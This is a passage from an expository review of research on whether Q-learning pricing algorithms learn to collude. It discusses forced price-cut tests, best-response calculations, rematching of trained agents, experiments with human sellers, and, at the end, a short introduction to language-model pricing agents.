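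For the 15-price market, Calvano and colleagues separately checked whether each agent's play was a best response to the other's policy, which would rule out an oversight like seller 2's. They calculated that this was true in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used an exact calculation and found mutual best responses in only one of 1,024 pairs.

### Averages and single runs

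Den Boer and colleagues also objected to how the 2020 study reported its results. Its main graph shows the average price path over 1,000 sessions, and its tables show average price changes. If the rival cut its price by 0.40 in half of the sessions and did nothing in the other half, the average would show a cut of 0.20 that occurred in no session. The study also plots the spread across sessions, but these plots do not show whether individual sessions follow the average path, because they do not connect one round's price to the next in the same session. Den Boer and colleagues asked for a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme, a count of the sessions that meet it, and tests of permanent price increases and cuts as well as one-round cuts.

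Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since supplied much of that count. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 2020 market, each for 2 million rounds and with its own random seed, then froze the policies. They forced one agent in each pair to make the most profitable one-round price cut and followed both prices for 40 rounds:

| What happened after the cut | Pairs (of 1,024) |
|---|---|
| The rival lowered its price | 1,013 |
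| Both prices returned to the old price or cycle | 1,006 |
| The cut lost money overall | 946 |

The rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, from a starting price of 1.78, and took 4.7 rounds to return. Averaging therefore did not create the pattern. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, also replicated the 2020 study and found the same price war and recovery.

Unlike the original training, this training ran for a fixed number of rounds rather than until the policies were stable, and it restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds. To check whether these differences mattered, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, without restarts. All five showed the pattern, and the one-round cut lost money in each.

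In 78 of the 1,024 pairs, the cut was profitable because the rival's response was too mild. Frick studied agents that use neural networks instead of a Q-table, and likewise found that about 20 percent of the simulations in which a deviation was profitable still showed the punishment pattern. More training did not make the punishment stronger. A price that falls and then recovers therefore doesn't prove that the cut was unprofitable, so researchers have to calculate what the deviation earned.

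Even an unprofitable deviation does not prove that the rival retaliated. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that agents can learn schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, in which the agent that deviates punishes itself.

### Price rises also start price wars

A seller that raises its price above the shared level increases its rival's profit and reduces its own. If both charge 1.78 and one moves to 1.93 for a round, the rival's profit rises from about 0.32 to 0.40, and the profit of the seller that raised its price falls to 0.26. The rival therefore does not need to retaliate to discourage the increase.

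The agents do retaliate against price cuts, but Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price below its usual level, and prices then returned as they had after a cut. The rival's price fell to about 1.51 on average, compared with about 1.47 after a cut, a difference of one step on the price grid.

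Calvano and colleagues had seen signs of this in the data from their 2020 study. In the online appendix, they averaged the policies from sessions in which both agents had settled at 1.78. The average policy has a spike at that price pair and much lower prices everywhere else. They describe the response to upward deviations as a punishment too, though a milder one than the response to large cuts.

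In a 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues replied to Epivent and Lambin that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion. Grim trigger also punishes price rises, because it prescribes the high price only if everyone has charged exactly the agreed price in the past. The rule is simple, and punishing harmless departures doesn't reduce profits as long as nobody makes them.

The reply is correct in theory, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behavior can be part of an equilibrium. But it does not explain how the agents learned this behavior. A theorist can choose grim trigger because it is simple, but a Q-learning agent adopts a response only because that response has the highest estimated value. Calvano and colleagues called it puzzling that agents learning by trial and error punish higher prices, and left the question for further research.

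Epivent and Lambin also found that some agents settled on prices that earned them less than one-round competition, and punished departures from those prices too. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when most of the permitted prices were below the competitive one, and the agents punished moves up toward it. Repeated-game theory allows such equilibria, but sellers trying to collude would not choose one. Because agents can punish departures from prices that are bad for both sellers, punishment of departures from high prices is weak evidence that they discovered the benefits of cooperating.

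### Why prices return from almost anywhere

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the recovery after a price war follows from how frozen policies work, although it looks like a decision to resume cooperation. Each of the 225 price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so within 225 rounds the market must reach a pair it has already visited, and then repeat itself. Prices will therefore settle into a repeating pattern after any disturbance, and the only uncertainty is whether it is the pattern they followed before.

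In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs, there is one attractor and its basin contains all 225 price pairs. The agents in these pairs will therefore end up at that attractor whatever prices an experimenter forces on them for one round.

The 2020 figure was similar, at 92 percent of sessions. According to the online appendix, the return took a median of five rounds and rarely more than ten. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents systematically restart cooperation, even after both have departed from it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that the return cannot be a specific response to undercutting, because it would happen no matter what came before it.

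To find out how much of the return comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers from the same range as the trained values. They ran the forced-deviation test on these too, with five starting points for each pair:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair (average) | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of price pairs in the largest basin (average) | 99.3% | 77.5% |
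| Trials that returned to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Rounds needed to return (average) | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to prices with an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random policies, which contain no strategy, returned to their old prices after a forced cut in 70 percent of trials. Trained agents return only about 1.4 times as often, so a return is weak evidence of a learned scheme. Training made the return faster and more reliable, and usually led prices to settle at a high level, but these effects don't show whether the prices charged during the return make undercutting unprofitable.

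In their market with separate price changes, Conjeaud and colleagues made a related comparison of how agents reacted to price cuts before and after training. They measured how similar the price paths were with dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for paths moving at different speeds. This can show that training changed the reaction, which is a better test than the shape of the path alone, but it leaves the same question about profit unanswered.

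The attractor result weakens the evidence for punishment, but it is not evidence against punishment. In the two-price market, a pair of win-stay lose-shift sellers also has a single attractor that every state leads to. So does the pair in the counterexample:

| Last round (seller 1, seller 2) | Two win-stay lose-shift sellers | CCDC against CDCC |
|---|---|---|
| low, high | both low, then both high | both low, then both high |
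| low, low | both high | both high |
| high, low | both low, then both high | both high |

Both pairs always return to the high price. They differ only in the last row, where seller 2 has undercut and seller 1 lowers its price in one pair but not in the other. Counting attractors cannot reveal this difference, even though it determines whether seller 2 has a reason to keep its price high.

### The overshooting argument

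After a small price cut, both prices first fell further, for instance to about 1.55 after a cut from 1.78 to 1.74. Calvano and colleagues called this overshooting. They thought that a punishment would naturally produce it and had argued that a mere drift back to a resting point would not explain it.

Overshooting rules out a smooth return, in which each round brings prices closer to their old level. But a Q-table need not produce smooth changes in price. The agent learns the rows for the price pairs (1.74, 1.78) and (1.78, 1.78) separately, so its next price after one pair can be far from its next price after the other. If each agent's next price were random, both would be below 1.74 in 28 percent of cases.

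Randomness alone would not produce the regular pattern, however. Random responses would average 1.70, but the trained agents' responses averaged about 1.55, so something in training must have lowered them. The cause could have been experience of retaliation, or it could have been early training, when both agents explored heavily and the best price against a random rival was 1.58. An agent that later learned to price high in the few states it regularly visited, and kept its earlier responses in the others, would have the spike that Calvano and colleagues found in the average policy. It would also drop to a low price after any unfamiliar event, including a price rise.

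Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favor this kind of explanation. As exploration fades, the agents spend nearly all their time around a few price pairs, and the estimates for other pairs keep their starting values or depend on a few samples. At the settings used in 2020, the starting values had mostly disappeared by the end, but many of the samples that replaced them came from rounds when the rival was still erratic.

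Calvano and colleagues partly answer this, because they found that the agents began to cooperate before exploration had faded. Random price cuts kept interrupting the high prices during that period, so the agents had some chance to learn what follows a cut. The overshooting by itself fits both explanations, but a record of when each agent last corrected the entries it uses after a cut would help to decide between them.

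A seller that undercuts the agent once loses the same amount of money whether the agent drops to 1.55 out of habit or because it has learned to retaliate.

### Telling a threat from a return to rest

If there is no threat, the size or form of the Q-table is not the cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two punishing policies by hand, both of which assign one price to each of the same 225 states. The first charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The second starts punishing in the same way, but continues whenever its own last price was low. They tested both against a scripted rival that undercut for five rounds and then returned to the high price. The first policy punished for five rounds and then raised its price again, while the second never stopped punishing.

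Plotted over all 225 states, these two handmade policies form clean bands of high and low prices, while the trained policies look like a random scatter of the two. This shows that the agents did not learn these particular rules. But the rules are a poor standard for what punishment looks like, because neither would pass the original test against a copy of itself. After a forced cut, two copies of the permanent punisher would never recover, and two copies of the forgiving one would endlessly take turns punishing each other for the last punishment.

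A version of win-stay lose-shift for 15 prices would pass. Suppose each seller charges 1.78 if both charged 1.78 or both charged 1.47 in the last round, and charges 1.47 otherwise. This rule fits in the same table and contains a real threat. A seller can gain at most about 0.03 by undercutting a rival at 1.78, and in the next round the rival charges 1.47, which leaves the seller's profit about 0.10 below usual. No sequence of cuts avoids that loss, because the rival returns to 1.78 only after a round in which both sellers charged 1.47.

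Sellers that follow this rule would nevertheless produce several of the results that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso count against a punishment mechanism:

- A forced price rise would set off the same price war as a cut.
- All 225 price pairs would lead back to 1.78, none of them in more than two rounds.
- Their responses would bear little relation to one-round best responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared how each trained agent's price varies with the rival's last price against the price that would earn the most in a single round. The average rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. For the rule above, it would be about 0.12.

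Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the first point, since they note that a trigger rule may react to any departure. The other two results are no more decisive. Together with the random tables, they show that a price war followed by a recovery is poor evidence that agents are threatening each other, but agents that do so could produce all of these results.

Profit calculations can separate the two cases. A threat must leave a seller that deviates worse off than if it had not, and in the counterexample this condition fails when seller 2 deviates. In each run, a useful test therefore forces each agent in turn to deviate and compares its discounted profit with what it would have earned otherwise. The test must also cover more than one kind of deviation. With two prices, no plan of deviations is profitable if the rival responds to every undercut by pricing low. With 15 prices, the rival may respond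 with a price that is itself worth undercutting, so a seller that loses money on a single cut might still gain from a longer plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for each of their agents and found that it raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

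## Would a better-planned deviation pay?

A threat sustains a high price only if every way of departing from that price loses money. The one-round price cut is only one way to depart. A full plan for the deviating seller specifies a price to charge after each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. With 15 prices to choose from, there are 15²²⁵ such plans, a number with 265 digits.

A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would make money, as in this invented example. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 in the standard market, so each earns 0.322 per round. After almost any departure from that price, the rival drops to 1.54. If both sellers charged 1.54 in the last round, the rival returns to 1.78. If the rival charged 1.54 and the other seller charged 1.51, the rival jumps to 1.97. This jump serves no purpose, but trained policies are irregular enough to contain entries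 like it.

| Round | Single cut: seller's and rival's price | Seller's profit | Planned deviation: seller's and rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58, 1.78 | 0.353 | 1.58, 1.78 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.252 | 1.51, 1.54 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.66, 1.97 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.51, 1.54 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 1.66, 1.97 | 0.427 |

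At δ = 0.95, the single cut costs the seller about 0.6 percent of its discounted profit. If it instead keeps alternating between 1.51 and 1.66, it gains about 5 percent.

### Solving for the best plan

Nobody has to search through all the plans. Once the rival's policy is frozen, the seller faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states. The rival responds only to last round's prices, so the seller's best next price depends only on those prices too. Let r′ be the price that the rival's policy prescribes after the last pair. The most that the seller can earn from that pair onward is

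V(last pair) = the highest value, over the 15 prices p, of π(p, r′) + δ × V(p, r′)

Each pair has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. A computer finds it by starting from arbitrary values and applying the formula repeatedly. At δ = 0.95, each pass removes at least 5 percent of the remaining error, so 300 passes leave less than a millionth of the initial error. The gain from the best plan is V at the prices where the agents settled, minus what the seller earns there by following its own policy.

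This calculation also fixes a weakness of the forced-deviation test, where some of the loss may come from the deviating agent's own bad choices after round 1. Calvano and colleagues remarked that it is tempting to see the deviating agent as taking part in its own punishment. The best plan contains no bad choices, so if it is still unprofitable, the rival's policy must be the reason.

### Half the sessions, or one pair in a thousand

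In 2020, Calvano and colleagues checked how close their agents came to best responses. At the settings they studied most closely, both agents played a best response on the path, meaning at the prices they actually charged, in 50.5 percent of sessions. On average, an agent gave up 0.2 percent of its profit by not playing a best response, a measure they call Q-loss. Across all their settings, the average never exceeded 1.2 percent.

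The agents reached equilibrium in 69 percent of sessions where both charged the same constant price, but in only 29 percent of those with two-round price cycles and 2.5 percent of those with longer cycles. Many of the failures were small, because the ideal price was not on the list of prices the agents could choose from and an agent had picked the one just above or just below it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained agents.

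A stricter standard is subgame perfection, which requires a best response after every price pair, including pairs the agents never reach in ordinary play. The agents almost never met it. Averaged over all 225 states, the Q-loss was 1.8 percent. In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues report that both agents respond optimally in roughly 5 to 30 percent of states, depending on the settings.

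Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the 225-state problem for each of their 2,048 agents. Here, by contrast, the best plan raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had two such agents. The single cut still failed to pay in 92 percent of pairs, gaining 0.035 on average in the first round and losing 0.208 afterward.

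In the five pairs trained to the 2020 stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the training schedule probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.2 and 17.5 percent.

### Can both numbers be right?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss is what an agent could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its own policy, starting from the prices it normally charges. An agent following the best plan can move away from those prices and keep deviating. On this reading, the seller in the example above would have a Q-loss of zero, although it could gain 5 percent.

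A multi-step deviation can gain a lot even if each step gains little. Its total gain is the discounted sum of the one-step gains along its route, each measured against returning to the old policy. At δ = 0.95, the weights in that sum add up to 20, so a plan that gains 17.5 percent needs an average of about 0.9 percent per step. If the 1.8 percent Q-loss over all states is also a one-step figure, the gains available once the seller has left the usual prices are more than large enough.

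It is harder to say whether the one-step reading is correct. Calvano and colleagues wrote that fixing the rival's policy gave them a system of linear equations. That fits the one-step reading, because the equations are linear only if the agent's own later choices are also fixed. If the agent instead picks the best price in every later round, each equation contains a maximum, as the formula for V does. Yet in the appendix, they define the Q-loss as the gap between an agent's actual payoff and its payoff from a best response to the rival's policy. Under that definition, the Q-loss is the quantity Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed, and the two results conflict.

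The 2020 data on single price cuts offer a rough check. When both agents charged 1.78, each of the nine possible price cuts was unprofitable in 96 to 99 percent of cases. If these outcomes were independent, neither agent would have a profitable single cut in about 65 percent of sessions. This is very close to the 69 percent equilibrium share reported for sessions with a common constant price. A test against all plans is stricter and should have given a lower share, probably much lower with policies this irregular. The comparison favors the one-step reading, but it is only suggestive because the outcomes are surely not fully independent.

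Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made their programs public as *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"*, so anyone can settle the question by reading the code. If the one-step reading is right, about half of the 2020 sessions deterred every one-step price change. That is still a substantial result, but it would not show that a smart opponent could gain little.

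### What counts as equilibrium with two prices

In the two-price market, the 1,000 simulated runs of den Boer and colleagues ended as follows:

| Final pair of strategies | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both win-stay lose-shift | 41% |
| Both grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always defect | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | about 53% |

They concluded that Q-learning does not systematically learn to collude, since most runs did not end in a collusive equilibrium. That is true under their strict definition, which requires a best response in all four states. The 53 percent is therefore not comparable with the 2020 figure for play on the path.

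At δ = 0.95, neither seller can gain by leaving the high price if each prices high after both priced high and prices low after being undercut. Four of the 16 strategies do this, so 16 pairs deter undercutting by either seller. In only two of those pairs, mutual grim trigger and mutual win-stay lose-shift, each seller also responds optimally in every other state. The other 14 pairs count as "no equilibrium", even though they sustain high prices by deterring undercutting.

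Some of the high pricing outside the two collusive equilibria may therefore come from these 14 pairs, and some from sellers that overlook a profitable price cut. Den Boer and colleagues did not classify those runs further. Checking in each run whether a seller could profit from the best-planned deviation from the high price would show how much of the high pricing was spurious.

Den Boer and colleagues also object that a small Q-loss is not evidence of collusion, because competitive pricing is an equilibrium too. The objection is fair for Q-loss alone, but a true best response is informative when prices are high. A seller could profitably undercut a passive rival at such prices, so if no plan would raise its profit, the rival's policy must be making undercutting costly. The 2020 sessions classed as equilibria had an average profit gain of 85 percent, and they would be strong evidence of deterrence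 if the check covered all plans.

### Agents that learn faster

Frick tested a newer learning method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses two neural networks: a critic that estimates what each price will earn in the long run, and an actor that sets the price. Unlike in a Q-table, experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. The agents can charge any price within the range instead of choosing from a list. They reached their final behavior within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning, but that is still almost six years at one hour per period.

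Frick ran 100 simulations, froze the policies and forced each agent to make the most profitable one-round price change. This change did not pay in 36 percent of cases. The average profit gain was only about 30 percent, below the 40 percent Frick gives for sellers that price at random.

When a deviation did pay, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent or less. Gains this small are compatible with no punishment at all, so they don't show that the agents came close to deterring deviation. Frick averages the gain over 100 rounds without discounting, so a 20 percent gain in one round shows up as 0.2 percent. There was also little to gain. A profit gain of 30 percent corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.56, and from there the best one-round price cut raises profit by only about 1 percent. Averaged over 100 rounds, that is 0.01 percent even if the rival does not react. The median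 gain across all of Frick's tests was 0.003 percent, and a quarter of the gains were above 0.017 percent.

The 36 percent is also hard to interpret on its own, because the share of unprofitable deviations was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. An agent that already charges roughly its best one-round price gains nothing by switching to it, so it passes the test without facing a threat. The test is informative only where prices are high enough to make undercutting attractive.

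Frick also repeated the cut for five rounds. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when they lasted one round, 83 percent remained unprofitable. About one in six became profitable through repetition alone, though again by very little. A search over all plans might find more, and it would be feasible. Each frozen policy depends on only two prices, so a researcher could solve the decision problem on a fine grid of price pairs.

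In one of Frick's comparisons, high prices almost certainly came from a failure to learn. Agents trained with another method, proximal policy optimization, reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods, but they did so by charging high prices unconditionally. At a profit gain of 80 percent, a seller facing such a rival could earn nearly 8 percent more in every round by undercutting it.

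### How large a missed gain matters

A learning agent is unlikely to match the best plan exactly, and a price grid alone can produce small errors, so a missed gain needs a benchmark. A natural one is what the seller could gain if its rival never reacted, which is 9.7 percent for two sellers at 1.78. If the best plan gains much less than this, the rival's policy removes most of the incentive to undercut. If it gains as much or more, the policy offers no protection against a seller that knows it. Against win-stay lose-shift, the best plan gains nothing, whereas seller 2 in den Boer and colleagues' counterexample can collect the full gain.

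By this measure, an average of 17.5 percent is large. Part of it may come from pairs with unequal prices, where the higher-priced seller already does badly. A seller that charges 1.85 against a rival at 1.70 earns 0.250 and could earn 0.321 by lowering its price, a gain of 28 percent even if the rival keeps its price the same. The largest gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found was 93.7 percent. No seller in this market can earn more than 0.427 per round, so that agent must have been earning about 0.220 or less, which is below the competitive profit.

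A large missed gain shows that an agent has not learned its best response, but not that prices would become competitive if it did. When both sellers start at 1.78, a plan can gain more than 9.7 percent only by leading the rival to charge more than usual at least some of the time. The planned deviation in the opening example does this every second round, and the average price across the two sellers is still about 1.67, compared with 1.47 under competition. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report how much the best plans earn but not what prices they produce. Those prices would show whether high prices depend on the agents' mistakes or better play would mostly shift profit from one seller to the other.

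A firm would also have to be able to find the better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that the agents never try the deviations that would benefit them, and suggest that each agent's beliefs are correct for the prices it sees and untested elsewhere. Q-learning can learn the value of each step separately and link them, so it does not have to try a whole plan at once. But it needs accurate estimates for unusual price pairs, and exploration has almost stopped by the time the rival's policy has settled. Retraining avoids this problem. Courthoud found that when only one algorithm is retrained, it learns to exploit its colluding rival, so a firm would not have to know the rival's policy or solve any equations.

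Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because it works against a single price cut but not against the best-planned deviation. For the 15-price agents, that description fits better than either "collusion" or "failure to learn" alone. A manager who undercut the rival for one round would usually lose money and return to the high price, while one who retrained the firm's agent against the same rival would probably find a more profitable strategy.

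## Does the behavior belong to the agent or to the pair?

Unlike a best-response calculation, which keeps each agent with the rival it trained against, a rematching test pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers then check whether prices stay high. They should if each agent has learned a portable strategy, meaning one that works against rivals it has never met, but they should collapse if the original partners have only learned to adapt to each other.

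### Changing partners after training

Calvano and colleagues ran the first version of the rematching test in 2020, switching exploration off but letting the rematched agents keep updating their Q-tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and the researchers concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. Profits then recovered, and the agents settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before.

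That recovery is hard to interpret, because the agents may have reused something they knew or learned again from scratch. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, removed the ambiguity by freezing the policies. Their agents chose among 20 prices and earned profit gains of 70 to 87 percent with their original partners. With new partners, their profits fell to the competitive level on average, and running the market for longer did not raise them. When the agents could update their policies again, high profits returned, but too slowly to be practical in a real market.

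Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test with the 1,024 pairs from their forced-deviation experiment. Over 2,000 random rematchings, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. When the rematched agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138. To keep prices high, two agents therefore need compatible responses once prices have left the shared level, as well as the shared price itself.

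These strangers priced well below the 1.70 that random sellers charge on average. In their original pairs, the agents responded to a forced price cut by charging about 1.47 on average, and they seem to respond to a stranger's unfamiliar prices with similarly low ones. The original partners then return to their earlier prices, but strangers usually do not.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when rematched agents keep learning for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes. Each firm chooses from ten options, each combining a type of starting policy with a learning rate. In one equilibrium, both firms choose a learning rate of 0.5 and policies that colluded in training but are easy to exploit. These agents reach a profit gain of about 70 percent.

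Agents that started from random policies with the same learning rate reached about 65 percent against each other, so most of the recovery did not require anything the agents had learned with their old partners. The recovery depended on high starting estimates in the agents' Q-tables, which Luo and colleagues had rescaled to match the value of collusive play. The agents colluded less when these estimates started lower.

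### High prices that survive without a threat

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that saw only their own last price. In markets with higher production costs, these agents still learned to earn high profits, and they earned virtually the same when paired with agents they had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. But no threat of retaliation supports the high prices, because these agents cannot see a price cut, and a rival could undercut them forever without provoking a response.

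In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) found the same contrast in a randomized experiment. They trained Q-learning agents in a version of the 2020 market with 33 prices. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, while others changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain over training by 0.27, and the effect was positive in all 20 paired runs.

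It also appeared when the agents could not see their rival's prices. For fixed partners in those markets, a price cut of four steps paid off immediately and went unanswered from 80 percent of the starting points tested. After training, the team froze the policies and swapped the fixed partners. The profit gain fell by 0.33 among agents that could see their rival's prices and by 0.02 among those that could not. Only the agents that could not see their rival's prices, and so could not have learned to punish a price cut, passed this rematching test.

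Part of that drop may come simply from being paired with an unfamiliar partner. In a follow-up with simpler agents, those that had kept one partner throughout training lost 0.28 when paired with agents from another run, and those that had changed partners during training lost 0.18. The difference is too uncertain to show that training with several partners helps a policy transfer to new ones.

### Scripted opponents

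An agent with a portable strategy should also behave sensibly toward a rival that follows a simple rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran each of their 2,048 agents against nine scripted opponents. The agents' price index averaged 0.155 overall, ranging from 0.12 against a seller that always charges the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charges the monopoly price. These values correspond to prices of 1.53 and 1.57, so the average agent charged nearly the same price whatever its opponent did.

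One opponent played grim trigger and started by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it, which set off permanent low prices, and those agents never returned to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

The result is good evidence that the agents do not recognize an unfamiliar offer to cooperate, but weaker evidence that they never threatened their original partners. The trained pairs settled on many different prices, so a scripted opponent's cooperative price will be unfamiliar to many agents. For example, the 15-price version of win-stay lose-shift contains a real threat, but it cooperates only at 1.78 and would immediately undercut a grim-trigger seller whose cooperative price was 1.93.

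Agents with identical training also differed widely in how they reacted to a rival's last price. The rank correlation between their reactions and one-round best responses averaged 0.18 but ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across individual agents. Eschenbaum and colleagues likewise found pairs that had settled on the same high price but followed quite different price paths after a forced cut.

### Why agents are unprepared for strangers

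Lopes de Moraes and De Losso blame declining exploration, which leaves the agents with little experience with prices other than their usual ones. A new partner soon brings an agent into unfamiliar states, where its behavior is effectively untrained.

Under the 2020 exploration schedule, each agent makes only about 4,600 more random choices after the first million rounds, and both agents choose at random in the same round only about 42 times. If each agent has one usual price, 196 price pairs include neither agent's usual price. An agent exploring alone changes only one of the two prices, so these pairs occur mainly when both agents explore at once or while prices recover from a disturbance.

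If this explanation is right, a longer list of prices should make coordination harder, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by training 1,024 pairs on each of several price lists, always for 2 million rounds:

| Number of prices | Price pairs | Q-table entries per agent | Average price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
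| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

The prediction held, but the results for the longest price lists may have a simpler explanation, because those agents had probably learned very little, even about the prices they usually charged. An agent corrects one entry per round, so in 2 million rounds it can reach at most a quarter of a table with 8 million entries. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the price that the starting estimates in the 2020 market favor. With 100 or 200 prices, the index also hardly varied from pair to pair.

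Calvano and colleagues' agents reached a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, whereas an index of 0.24 corresponds to about 37 percent. The 2020 sessions ran until the policies stopped changing, which may explain much of the gap. The grid test therefore supports the view that agents need enough experience to coordinate. It does not isolate the effect of poor training in unusual states, because a longer price list also gives agents less experience of the usual states.

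### Can a real strategy fail with strangers?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a punishment mechanism would be a property of the individual agent, so they count the collapse when agents face partners they did not train with as evidence against such a mechanism. This test is too strict, because whether a response deters a rival depends on what the rival does next, and two agents can learn responses that work only together.

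*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game without threats in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together can agree on a lever and score every time, each playing a best response to its partner. But if separate pairs settle on levers at random, agents from different pairs will match only one time in ten. These mismatches show that the choice of lever was arbitrary, even though the original partners coordinated perfectly.

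The same can happen with punishment. Suppose that seller A comes from a pair that punishes by charging 1.47 and returns to 1.78 once both have charged 1.47. Seller B comes from a pair that does the same at 1.51. Within each original pair, undercutting loses money. If A and B meet, they behave as follows:

| Last round (seller A, seller B) | Seller A charges | Seller B charges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78, 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
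| 1.47, 1.47 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| 1.51, 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| Anything else | 1.47 | 1.51 |

Both sellers have a working threat and have learned the same high price, 1.78. If both start at that price, they stay there. From any of the other 224 price pairs, A ends up charging 1.47 and B 1.51 forever, because each is waiting for the other to match its punishment price. The average price index over all starting points is about 0.03, even lower than in the rematching experiments.

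The collapse rules out that most agents had learned one common punishment rule, but it cannot show whether an agent deterred its original partner. The best-response calculations test this directly, and they show that deterrence was incomplete. However, Luo and colleagues identified a group of Q-learning policies that kept profits relatively high for both sellers even when the rival played a best response. They found no credible threats among their trained pairs, but a punishment can deter a rival without being credible.

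### A punishment rule that works on people

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) tested a Q-learning agent against human sellers. The market was much simpler than the 2020 one. Sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 and had no costs. Sixty buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price was at most 4. The competitive benchmark was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

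Werner trained agents against each other in millions of simulated markets. He selected one that earned high profits across all states and usually played a best response to its training partner, because he reasoned that a firm would want an agent that strangers could not easily exploit. That agent had learned win-stay lose-shift. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1, and otherwise charged 1. In markets with two sellers, the 100 agents that scored best on these criteria had all learned exactly this rule. Across all the learning settings he tried, only 5 percent of agents had learned it, and another 29 percent had learned versions with different prices.

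The agent then played, with its policy frozen, against people who did not know its rule. The average market price was 2.61, compared with 2.48 between two people and 3.97 between two agents. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Werner estimated that by the last of three repeated games, 61 percent of participants always cooperated with the agent, 10 percent always charged 1, and 29 percent tried to exploit it by charging 3 whenever it returned to 4.

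Undercutting the agent earned less than cooperating with it. A seller that cooperated earned 4 × 30 = 120 per round. One that undercut at 3 earned 180, but in the next round both charged 1 and it earned only 30, for an average of 105. The agent's threat to retaliate therefore worked against sellers that had played no part in its training. With three sellers, though, the threat failed, because a person facing two such agents earned 80 per round by cooperating and an average of 100 by undercutting every second round.

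Here the punishment rule clearly belongs to the agent. It came from a deliberate search for a policy that would hold up against new rivals, in a market with only 36 price pairs, which an agent can explore far more thoroughly than the 225 in the 2020 market. A randomly chosen agent from the 2020 market had neither advantage.

Even a portable rule does not guarantee high prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) offered the same agent to 200 participants, half of whom could override its prices. Another 100 set prices without it. By the last of five repeated games, prices were higher in the markets without access to the agent. The researchers found that participants repeatedly overrode the agent's recommendations and undercut its prices, which made others less willing to use it.

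## Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has learned from a vast amount of text, including accounts of cartels and price wars, before it sets its first price. A firm can instruct it in ordinary language and use it immediately.

A language-model agent has no Q-table, and its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. It keeps what it learns about a particular market as text, usually a record of past prices and profits and notes to itself. Missed exploration is a weaker explanation for high prices here, because the agent can know that undercutting attracts buyers without having tried it. It becomes more plausible that the agent is imitating what it has read about how sensible sellers behave, or reacting to the wording of its instructions. In either case, it could keep prices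 high without working out what a price cut would cost.

### Language models in the standard market

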